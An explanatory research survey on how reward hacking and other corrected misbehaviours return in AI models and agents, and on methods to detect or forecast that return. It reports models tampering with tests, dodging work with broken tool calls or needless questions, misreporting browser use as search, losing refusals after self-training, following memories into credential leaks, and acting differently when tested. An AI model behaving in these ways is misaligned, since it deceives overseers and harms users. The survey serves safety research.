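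To fix the problem for later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Neither step could help GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. The instruction only suppresses the habit, which the model still has. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

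A coding agent's successor could inherit test tampering in the same way if it is trained on transcripts from before the correction. The developers would have to correct the training data and the reward as well as the agent.

### A coding model that updates every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding model, Composer, which it trains on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process as of March 2026. The company gives users a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from their sessions, and turns their responses into rewards. It then updates all the weights, runs tests to check that the new version isn't worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

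The short cycle keeps the training data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy even with such data, and that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. When they compared versions of Composer 1.5, 2.28% more of the new version's edits stayed in users' code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and the new version responded 10.3% faster.

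This is online learning in the full sense, and it led to at least two exploits. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally left cases with invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

The model learned this even though leaving a case out doesn't reward it. The two-option model suggests how this could happen. On a hard task, most honest attempts fail, and each failure makes an honest attempt less likely. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, a broken command becomes more likely even though it is never rewarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as bad examples.

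The second exploit was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking another question a worse choice than making a risky edit. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the rate of editing.

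Both were new exploits. Cursor does not report having trained Composer to avoid broken commands or needless questions before they became common. It also does not follow either behavior through later rounds of training, so we can't tell from its account whether the repairs lasted. The repairs changed what the reward favored, which should work better in continued training than correcting the behavior once under the old reward. With an update every five hours, training on the faulty reward would have started to reinforce the exploits again almost at once.

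### Do real users catch cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on a live product, because the model can exploit every step from collecting data to computing the reward. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. When a model cheats in a simulated task, it gets a higher score and nothing outside the test reveals the problem. Real users want working software and will complain if they don't get it, so the company can treat each attempt at cheating as a bug report and use it to improve the reward.

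Simulated training does have the weakness they describe. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it. It may then learn tricks that raise its reward only in the simulation. Cursor also reports that training Composer 2.5 on many artificial tasks caused unexpected reward hacking. In one type of task, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and it succeeded if the program's tests passed.

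The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues themselves say. In both of their examples, it didn't. Users who received a broken command may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those cases. In the second example, the company found the problem by monitoring edits, and a user who gets a reasonable-sounding question may not realize that the model is avoiding work.

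Users can also like a behavior that is bad for them. GPT-4o's sycophantic version did well with the users who tried it, and in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments some simulated users rewarded harmful advice. Real users are therefore better at catching failures they notice and dislike, such as a program that crashes, than flattery or a flaw that stays hidden for weeks. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, which is too soon for many bugs to appear.

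### Agents that train on tasks they write themselves

Some experimental agents update their weights without any users. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the safety of several of these systems before and after they trained themselves. It calls harmful changes from such training "misevolution".

In Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding problems and solves them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, and the model trains on the results with reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues gave four such models 400 harmful requests. They also asked the two that specialized in code to write 160 malicious programs.

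| Starting model | Safe answers before | Safe answers after | Malware requests refused before | Malware requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 64.0% | 59.5% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 64.8% | 57.0% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coder | 70.5% | 63.5% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, coder | 66.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 5.0% |

All four models became less safe, including on two other sets of harmful requests. Shao and colleagues looked through the training data that one of the coder models had written for itself and found only ordinary coding tasks. In separate runs, they measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline.

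The coder models lost far more of their refusals on malware requests than on general ones. A request for a malicious program looks much like the coding problems they had trained on, so the models may have learned to answer anything in that form with code. Yoon and colleagues also found in their unlearning experiments that the form of new training data can matter more than its topic.

Only some of these results count as the return of a suppressed behavior, because the two base models had never been corrected. SEAgent is a stronger candidate. It learns to operate a computer by practicing on tasks that another component makes gradually harder. Before this training, it refused a request to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten people, but afterwards it complied. Across 140 risky situations, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites,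 the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

SEAgent had also become much better at using software, which may account for some of the increase, since an agent that uses software badly fails at harmful tasks too. But the researchers also counted how often the agent intended something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded, and this increased in most categories. In one category, websites that ask visitors to prove they are human, unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Each category had only about 14 cases, so the figures for single categories are rough.

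Shao and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning caused the decline in Absolute Zero. They ran SFT on the original model, using all the problems that the 7-billion-parameter coder model had solved correctly during its training. The original model's rate of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25% after SFT, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They take this to suggest that the pressure to do well at the task is a main cause. The result also fits the evidence that on-policy learning does less damage than SFT. The correct solutions came from many stages of the run, so most were off-policy for the original model, even though versions of the same model had written them.

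The researchers then tried to repair the smaller base model after its self-training, using DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. This raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%. They conclude that the repair was only partly effective.

The remaining gap, however, is five answers out of 400. Each rate has a random variation of about 2.4 percentage points, so the repair may have fully restored the original level, or the real gap may be larger. The 4.5-point decline in this one model is also uncertain, although the same decline in all four models and on several tests is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers report no further self-training after the repair, so their results don't show whether it would last.

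### Fixed weights and a growing history

Many deployed agents keep the same weights after release but store a record of earlier tasks and read parts of it before starting a new one. A language model adapts to whatever is in its prompt, so this record can change the agent's behavior much as training would. Deleting the record restores the original agent, whereas undoing training requires a saved copy of the old weights.

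*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studied whether a record of past choices and their rewards can undo a correction. In one test from the 2025 version, a model plays a character who has a rule to follow. For example, a baker may buy flour only from Store A, although Store B is cheaper. The researchers first trained copies of two models with DPO or GRPO to follow such rules. They then froze the weights and ran six rounds in which breaking the rule always earned a higher reward. Before each round, the model saw its earlier choices and the reward for each.

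The last column of the table shows how much the odds of breaking the rule grew from the first round, when the model had no history, to the sixth.

| Model | Rule broken in round 1 | Rule broken in round 6 | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 50.0% | 73.4% | 2.8 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 18.8% | 45.3% | 3.6 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 7.8% | 20.3% | 3.0 times |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 42.2% | 57.8% | 1.9 times |
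| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 29.7% | 43.8% | 1.8 times |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 23.4% | 46.9% | 2.9 times |

By the end, rule-breaking in both corrected Qwen models had returned to slightly above the original rate of 42.2%. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment is fragile and decays with feedback.

The results from the untrained models weaken that conclusion, since these models also broke the rule more often as their history grew. In most cases, the odds of breaking the rule grew by a similar factor in the corrected and untrained models. The corrected models seem to have responded to the same evidence in much the same way, but from a lower starting point. Only the Qwen model trained with GRPO had odds that grew clearly faster than those of its untrained version. In round 6, all four corrected models still broke the rule less often than their untrained versions, and for the Llama model trained with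 GRPO the difference was large. With 64 test prompts, one prompt changes a rate by about 1.6 points, so small differences between the growth factors mean little.

The rules were also deliberately ethically neutral, so that the models would have no moral reason to follow them when breaking them was more profitable. A correction against harmful behavior might last longer. A deployed agent would also rarely get such consistent evidence that breaking a rule leads to better results.

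### Is using a tool a fair test of alignment?

The 2026 revision tests a different preference, whether an agent solves problems by writing and running Python code or by reasoning without it. Han and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to use code on problems that benefit from it, then gave it a series of easy problems it could solve without code. Before each new problem, the agent summarized its experience and chose a method. In the last round, it faced one of 157 hard problems.

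Over five rounds, the GRPO-trained model's use of code fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, while the untrained model's fell from 45.2% to 24.8%. The GRPO correction made the model use code more at first, but after a run of easy problems, the corrected model used it less than the untrained one. By the end, the corrected model used code on 27 problems and the untrained model on 39, a difference that could be partly due to chance.

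Tool use is a poor stand-in for alignment in this setup. The prompt told the agent to maximize its reward, which was 1.2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Running code cost 0.7, and reasoning alone cost 0.2. If p is the chance of a correct answer with each method, code is the better choice only when:

$$1.2\,p_{\text{code}} - 0.7 > 1.2\,p_{\text{reasoning}} - 0.2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_{\text{code}} - p_{\text{reasoning}} > 0.42$$

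Code has to raise the chance of success by 42 percentage points to be worth using. On an easy problem that the agent always solves, reasoning earns 1.0 and code earns 0.5, so an agent that stops using code there is following its prompt. Even on a hard problem, an agent that solves it by reasoning 60% of the time earns more without code than with code that never fails.

The test is still relevant because it shows how a trained preference can give way to recent experience. The same prompt recommended code for complex problems, but the agent increasingly ignored that advice after succeeding on easy ones. It applied a lesson from easy problems to hard ones, where the lesson may be wrong. This is a failure of judgment, but it involves no harm, deception, or conflict with what the user wants.

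In the 2025 version of this experiment, a GRPO-trained model's accuracy on hard problems fell from 83% to 54% over four rounds. The researchers partly blame the loss of tool use, but the model initially used tools on only 8% of problems, so giving them up can explain at most 8 of the 29 points. Most of the decline must have another cause, and the researchers suggest that repeated easy problems reinforced shallow ways of solving them.

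### Collusion that everyone profits from

Han and colleagues also studied whether misbehavior spreads through a group by having eight copies of a model play three rounds of an investment game. Each agent decided whether to invest its money in a shared pool, and the researchers called investing collusion. If enough agents invested, everyone's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the investors lost 20% and the others kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had chosen and earned.

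The researchers had first trained some models not to invest, using either DPO or GRPO. When the game needed four investors to succeed, the model without this training initially invested 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Early success then led more agents to invest in games that required two or four investors. When a game required six or eight, early attempts usually failed, and investment had often fallen close to zero by the last round.

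A single success strongly encouraged investment. When a game needed four investors and succeeded in the first round, every agent trained with GRPO invested in the second. In one such game, five of the eight agents invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

The experiment shows that a group's shared history can quickly override a trained preference, and that failure can restore that preference just as quickly. But calling the behavior collusion is misleading. Collusion normally means that a group gains at someone else's expense, as when companies agree to keep prices high. In this game nobody outside the group loses anything, and investors risk their own money for a gain that everyone shares, including agents that keep theirs. The prompts never mention collusion, and they describe a successful investment as successful cooperation. A model that learns to invest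 has learned a sensible strategy, which the correction had trained it to avoid without being given a reason.

### When memories weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues tested how memory affects behavior that is more clearly unsafe. SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and wrote down strategies from its experience. The researchers then asked the model to write malicious programs, with and without these notes in its prompt.

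The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working or nearly working malware rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining cases it wrote code that was incomplete, irrelevant or wrong. Telling the model to treat its memories only as references and to decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9% without reducing its success on a set of ordinary software problems.

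The weights did not change, so the agent kept the ability to refuse while the notes suppressed it. In this case, the residual representation supported the good behavior instead of the bad one.

An agent can also learn a new exploit from its memory. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records linked a bad action to high ratings. In one medical case, past patients had been happier with reassurance than with advice to go to the hospital. When a new patient reported a gunshot wound, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 told the patient to call emergency services, and explained that the earlier ratings must have come from people who weren't having an emergency.

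In one run of the 40 cases, unsafe responses ranged from 14 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the records, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response. The models did best when the stakes were obvious. Claude gave no unsafe responses in the 10 financial cases, one of which involved stealing from a grandmother's retirement account, but it gave one in each of the 10 customer-service cases, where the typical mistake was an unnecessary refund.

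The researchers had written these records to favor the wrong action, so the rates don't show how often ordinary experience would have the same effect. In a more natural experiment, they had a customer-service agent deal with simulated customers for 100 rounds and tested it every 10. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when unsafe responses suddenly became common. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is one run with 10 test questions, but it shows how a single event in an agent's memory can have a large effect. Safety declined gradually in the models that changed their weights through self-training.

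### Separating memory from changes in the work

A deployed agent may break more rules each month because its work has changed, not because of its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent handle 1,867 emails from the mailbox of one employee at the energy company Enron, dated January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's total number of safety violations kept rising, but so did the total for an agent with no memory. The emails had become more frequent and more sensitive as Enron approached collapse.

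To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the agent misbehaved with memory but not without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. For example, an assistant in a medical office might answer one patient's question with details from another patient's records.

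By this measure, violations still increased as memory grew. In two simulated offices, violations reached 30% to 50% of requests when agents used any of several types of memory that search widely through old records. An agent that relied on recent records stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. These requests were unusually risky because the researchers had picked ones that caused a violation in an earlier trial. Randomly selected requests produced lower rates but the same upward trend. Shuffling the earlier tasks usually left the trend in place, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

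The researchers also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two systems in which an agent works directly on the user's computer and keeps its memory in text files. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had earlier written itself a note describing a routine that would expose a password or other credential if followed. The researchers varied only the amount of harmless material around the note, from nothing to 20,000 tokens of ordinary developer work.

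More of this material led to more leaks in all seven combinations of model and system that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested. With the longest memory, GPT-5.4 leaked credentials in two tasks (10%) on OpenClaw and six (30%) on SecLaw. None of the agents pointed out that the routine was unsafe. The researchers suggest that safety instructions have less influence in a longer prompt, and that routine talk of configurations and services makes handling credentials seem normal.

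These tests involved no reward, and nothing in the added material favored leaking a password. An agent's safety training can therefore lose some of its effect as ordinary work accumulates, even if its weights stay fixed. *SEABench* (2026) uses a similar control for agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools, pairing each one with a copy that doesn't change. In one case, the agent that had updated itself disclosed access information that the task didn't require, while the unchanged copy kept it private.

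## How can a return be detected or predicted?

The most direct way to detect a return is to collect many outputs and count. If each output shows a behavior with probability p, the chance that n outputs contain no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, developers need:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a coding agent tampers with its tests once in 10,000 outputs on average, developers need to check about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they check 1,000 outputs and find no tampering, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

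*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion answers a day, a behavior that appears in 0.3% of answers would occur three million times daily, and one that appears in 1 in 10,000 would occur 100,000 times.

Detecting a rise takes even more data. Suppose tampering doubles from 1 to 2 cases in 10,000. In 30,000 outputs from each version, the developers would expect three cases before the rise and six after, a difference that often arises by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 235,000 outputs from each version.

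A person or program also has to recognize each case. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of reward hacking in coding models, set its automated monitors to flag 2% of passing solutions that models wrote before they learned to hack. At that setting, 10,000 outputs with one case of tampering would produce about 200 false alarms. The share of hacks the monitors caught also differed between models, mostly because the models hacked on different tasks. A rise in alarms after training may therefore mean only that the agent now hacks on tasks where hacking is easier to spot.

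### Estimating rates too low to observe

Researchers can calculate how likely a language model is to give a particular unwanted answer even if that answer never appears. Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast which failures will appear at a larger scale. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the behavior, then extrapolate from the riskiest ones. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume a straight line:

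$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big) = a + b \ln n$$

They fit the constants a and b to the ten riskiest queries in a small test set. In one experiment, they used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 similar requests would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be riskiest, and they rely on users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers. Developers would also have to repeat the forecasts after further training.

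Other methods estimate how often rare inputs trigger an output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two of them. Importance sampling searches for triggering inputs, then gives each one less weight the more the search favored it. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate how often they would reach the range that produces the output. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

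*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If 10% of internal states pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a second, and so on, eight steps reach 1 in 100 million. This method was more accurate than activation extrapolation in two of three models and about equal in the third. Activation extrapolation can still be the better choice when an underestimate would do much more harm than a false alarm. These experiments predicted single tokens in models with at most four layers,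 so they are far from estimating how often a commercial agent will tamper.

The research group EleutherAI tried importance sampling on a 20-billion-parameter model as SFT taught it to exploit flawed coding tests. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words y from a second copy that had already learned to exploit the tests, and let the model finish. They then averaged over many attempts:

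$$\hat{p} = \text{mean}\left[E \cdot \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

Here E is 1 if the attempt was an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the model would have written the opening words itself, and q(y) is their probability under the second copy. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was 3 in a billion, while plain sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The opening words from the second copy usually concerned exploiting the tests, but most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning and looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

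The trend in the estimates was more useful than the estimates themselves. EleutherAI tried to predict which types of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%, and scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trend over the first two checkpoints gave an AUC of 0.90, and adding a third checkpoint raised it to 1.00. The task was easy, though, because most of the 16 cases only required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

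### Testing throughout training

A behavior can fade and return within a few dozen steps, as it did when Wu and Tang's models stopped rewriting their tests and then resumed. Developers can catch such changes by giving every saved checkpoint the same test, but frequent testing produces more false alarms. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 checkpoints have a 99% chance of at least one. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces this to about 21% but delays the warning when a behavior does return.

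Developers can track the probability a model assigns to an unwanted answer, as well as how often that answer appears. *Objective Matters* (2026) measures the average probability of answers expressing manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic traits as fine-tuning continues. This measure would show a rise from 1% to 5% even if the model's most likely answer never changed. Still, a single answer may not represent the whole behavior. In EleutherAI's experiment, the trend in the probability of example exploits predicted later exploits no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.45.

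Another way to reduce the number of samples needed is to include tasks in the evaluation set where misbehavior is easy, which EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* calls canaries. If an agent tampers on 5% of canaries but on 0.01% of ordinary tasks, about 60 canary attempts give the same chance of seeing tampering at least once as 30,000 ordinary ones. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, partly to find out how well canaries work.

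The choice of canary task strongly affects how many attempts a developer needs to detect cheating. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks without telling them to cheat. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts at tasks involving a general research pipeline, such as certifying a model, and in 2.9% of attempts at more specific tasks. At these rates, a developer would need about nine attempts at the first kind of task, or about 100 at the second, to have a 95% chance of seeing the model cheat at least once.

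Developers should keep a canary's wording fixed when they compare checkpoints, because wording can also change the result. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very simple canary in which a hint points the model toward an odd number, and researchers count how often the model follows the hint when doing so is rewarded. A late checkpoint from reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an early one across different phrasings, but the phrasing also had a large effect.

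### Replaying real conversations

Models can often distinguish tests from real use, so their test results are a weaker guide to how they behave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled about 99% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations.

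Another way to predict misbehavior is to replay recent conversations with an older model, deleting its last answer and having the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests only 5.1% of the time. The researchers also recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 before checking the rates in real use. Across several model releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparable standard test existed. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

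The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the replay system and the real product. A developer who relied on that forecast would have thought a known problem had almost disappeared.

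OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a much smaller typical error, a factor of 1.5. The company warns that its tests can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can use a similar method without private data. When OpenAI replayed public conversations with GPT-5.1, calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate as in real use.

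### Can developers predict a return before training?

A behavior's starting rate can be a misleading predictor of its rate after training. Eshuijs and colleagues, who rewarded chat models for pleasing simulated users, sampled 100 answers from each model before training. Three of the Qwen models started with no harmful-exploitation gap and ended with very different ones. Larger models had somewhat smaller gaps in all three settings before training, although none of these correlations was statistically significant. After training, larger models had larger gaps than smaller models in two of the three settings.

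The researchers also checked whether seven safety benchmarks predicted the largest gap each model reached. The table shows rank correlations for three of them and for general capability. Higher benchmark scores mean safer behavior, so a useful safety benchmark should have a strong negative correlation with the gap.

| Measured before training | Therapy | Advice | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
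| Jailbreak benchmark | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Discrimination benchmark | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |

The sycophancy benchmark measures how readily a model adopts a user's stated opinion. It strongly predicted results in the advice setting, where models had to infer from users' writing what they wanted to hear. The political result was not statistically significant with only 11 models, and neither was the therapy result, which was in the opposite direction from the one expected. General capability predicted the advice results slightly better than the sycophancy score did, so the benchmark may partly measure how capable a model is.

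Relying on one setting can mislead. Models that scored as safer on the discrimination benchmark exploited users less in therapy but more in politics, and both correlations were statistically significant. Eshuijs and colleagues also measured how probable harmful answers were under each model. Within a family, larger models gave these answers lower probability, but this did not explain why the effect of size depended on the setting.

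The training setup also affects when hacking begins. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's outputs hack the reward. Some models that hacked more at the start reached onset later than models that hacked less. In one environment, programs that passed the visible tests but were simply wrong were common early on, and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually became dominant. Onset came earlier when models made more attempts per problem. It also came earlier when easy problems were put first, perhaps because honest solutions then became scarce later in training.

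The researchers built a simulator that tracks the probability of correct, hacking and other outputs for each problem. At each simulated step, it samples some outputs and updates the probabilities, including those for other problems. They fitted it to 10 training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new setups. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. The simulator needs example runs on the same problems in which hacking has already emerged. A developer who had watched an agent learn to tamper before correcting it would have such runs, but the researchers didn't test the simulator on corrected agents.

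### Signals inside the network

A model's hidden states may change before its behavior does. The simplest tool for detecting this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognize a property from hidden states. A related tool is an activation direction, which they calculate from examples with and without the property:

$$d = \text{mean}(h_{\text{with}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{without}})$$

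The product h · d then gives a score for any new hidden state h.

Wu and Tang calculated a direction for taking shortcuts from 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. During GRPO training, this direction separated hacking from other outputs with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and coding style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The direction barely changed when recalculated after training (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), so developers could have kept using the original. Scores on the direction rose along with hacking, so the result is better evidence for detecting hacking than for predicting it. The AUC doesn't give the number of false alarms, which depends on the threshold developers set.

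Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for hacking while a model was still writing. They trained classifiers on models fine-tuned with either no reward-hacking examples or only reward-hacking examples, then tested them on models fine-tuned with a mixture. They measured agreement with GPT-4o's judgments using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. The classifiers scored 1.00 on models with no hacking data. With 5% hacking data, they scored 0.91 for Falcon, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but rose toward the end in Qwen, so a monitor that reads only the start of an answer would work better for Llama.

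Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Lambert explains that software can extract one from a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then monitor the trait while the model is in use or check data before training on it. If an example's activations lie further along the direction than those of the model's own response would, training on it may strengthen the trait. Lambert notes that this check can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss.

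*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found an internal feature associated with a toxic persona that became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. When further training made the model behave well again, the feature's activity fell along with the misalignment scores. A feature that falls with the behavior can confirm a correction, but it is of little use for detecting any tendency that remains.

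These directions may also need updating. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they shifted during pretraining and stabilized toward the end. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to audit published models but leaves open whether its results hold after fine-tuning. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction did survive fine-tuning, but they tested only two small models. Any signal can also stop being a useful measurement once developers use it as a training target.

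### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Model diffing compares two versions of a model and looks for any difference, so researchers don't need to know what they are looking for, as they do with probes and persona vectors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that model diffing could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI's release tests missed, although nobody has shown this. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two versions give each possible next token and collects the tokens whose scores changed most. These tokens can reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do, even when the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning.

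Such comparisons can find real changes and still miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested one method based on the models' answers and another based on their internal features. Both detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice, but both missed that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its users were women. They found instead that the Gemma model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect.

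Tools for comparing models can also report differences that aren't in the models. Some methods train a separate network to describe both models as combinations of features, then look for features found in only one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial example in which researchers knew the true features. An apparent difference between shared and exclusive features showed up when the separate network had 1,024 slots for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 slots for 450. Developers should therefore confirm a reported difference by testing the models' behavior.

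### An early sign of reward hacking

Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for what a model learns before it starts hacking in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on tests with three known flaws. At each checkpoint, they showed it the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution could pass. Two other language models graded its replies. The researchers also looked for the same abilities in the coding model's hidden states.

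| Ability | Step when visible in hidden states | Step when visible in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong solution could pass | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, began around step 164. The main warning score is the share of wrong but accepted solutions for which the model showed all three abilities. It reached 0.35 about 40 steps earlier.

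The score also contained information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores reached an average hacking rate of 37% within 20 steps, compared with 5% for those with low scores. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

The hidden-state measurements separated high from low levels of each ability with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90. The directions used for these measurements came from step 200, after hacking had become common, so a developer watching a first training run could not have used them in time. A developer worried about a return can calculate directions in advance from an old checkpoint, because the agent has misbehaved before.

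False alarms come mainly from models that understand a flawed test without exploiting it. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to a correct reward, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its warning score stayed near 0.73. The score was wrong about current hacking for the rest of that training, but right about what would happen under a flawed reward.

### Retraining as an audit

The same experiment shows how developers can test a correction. They can copy the corrected agent, train the copy briefly under conditions that might bring the behavior back, and count the steps until it returns. Beigi and colleagues trained their model with the correct reward for 80 steps, then switched it back to the flawed tests. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas the original model took 164. The savings formula gives a saving of 87%.

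Some of that saving may have come from something other than a memory of hacking. The model had also spent 260 steps learning to program, and it resumed from a hacking rate of 3%, which would speed up the return of hacking under any policy gradient method. A better control would be to train a model on the correct reward for the same 260 steps before introducing the flawed tests.

A short audit can also end before a late rise like the one in Eshuijs and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The time of onset also varies by chance. In *SimHack*, the median onset in five real training runs differed by an average of 23.5% from the median in five more runs of the same setup. If ten audits all end without a return, the chance of a return in the next one could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning that limits what a clean sample of outputs can show.

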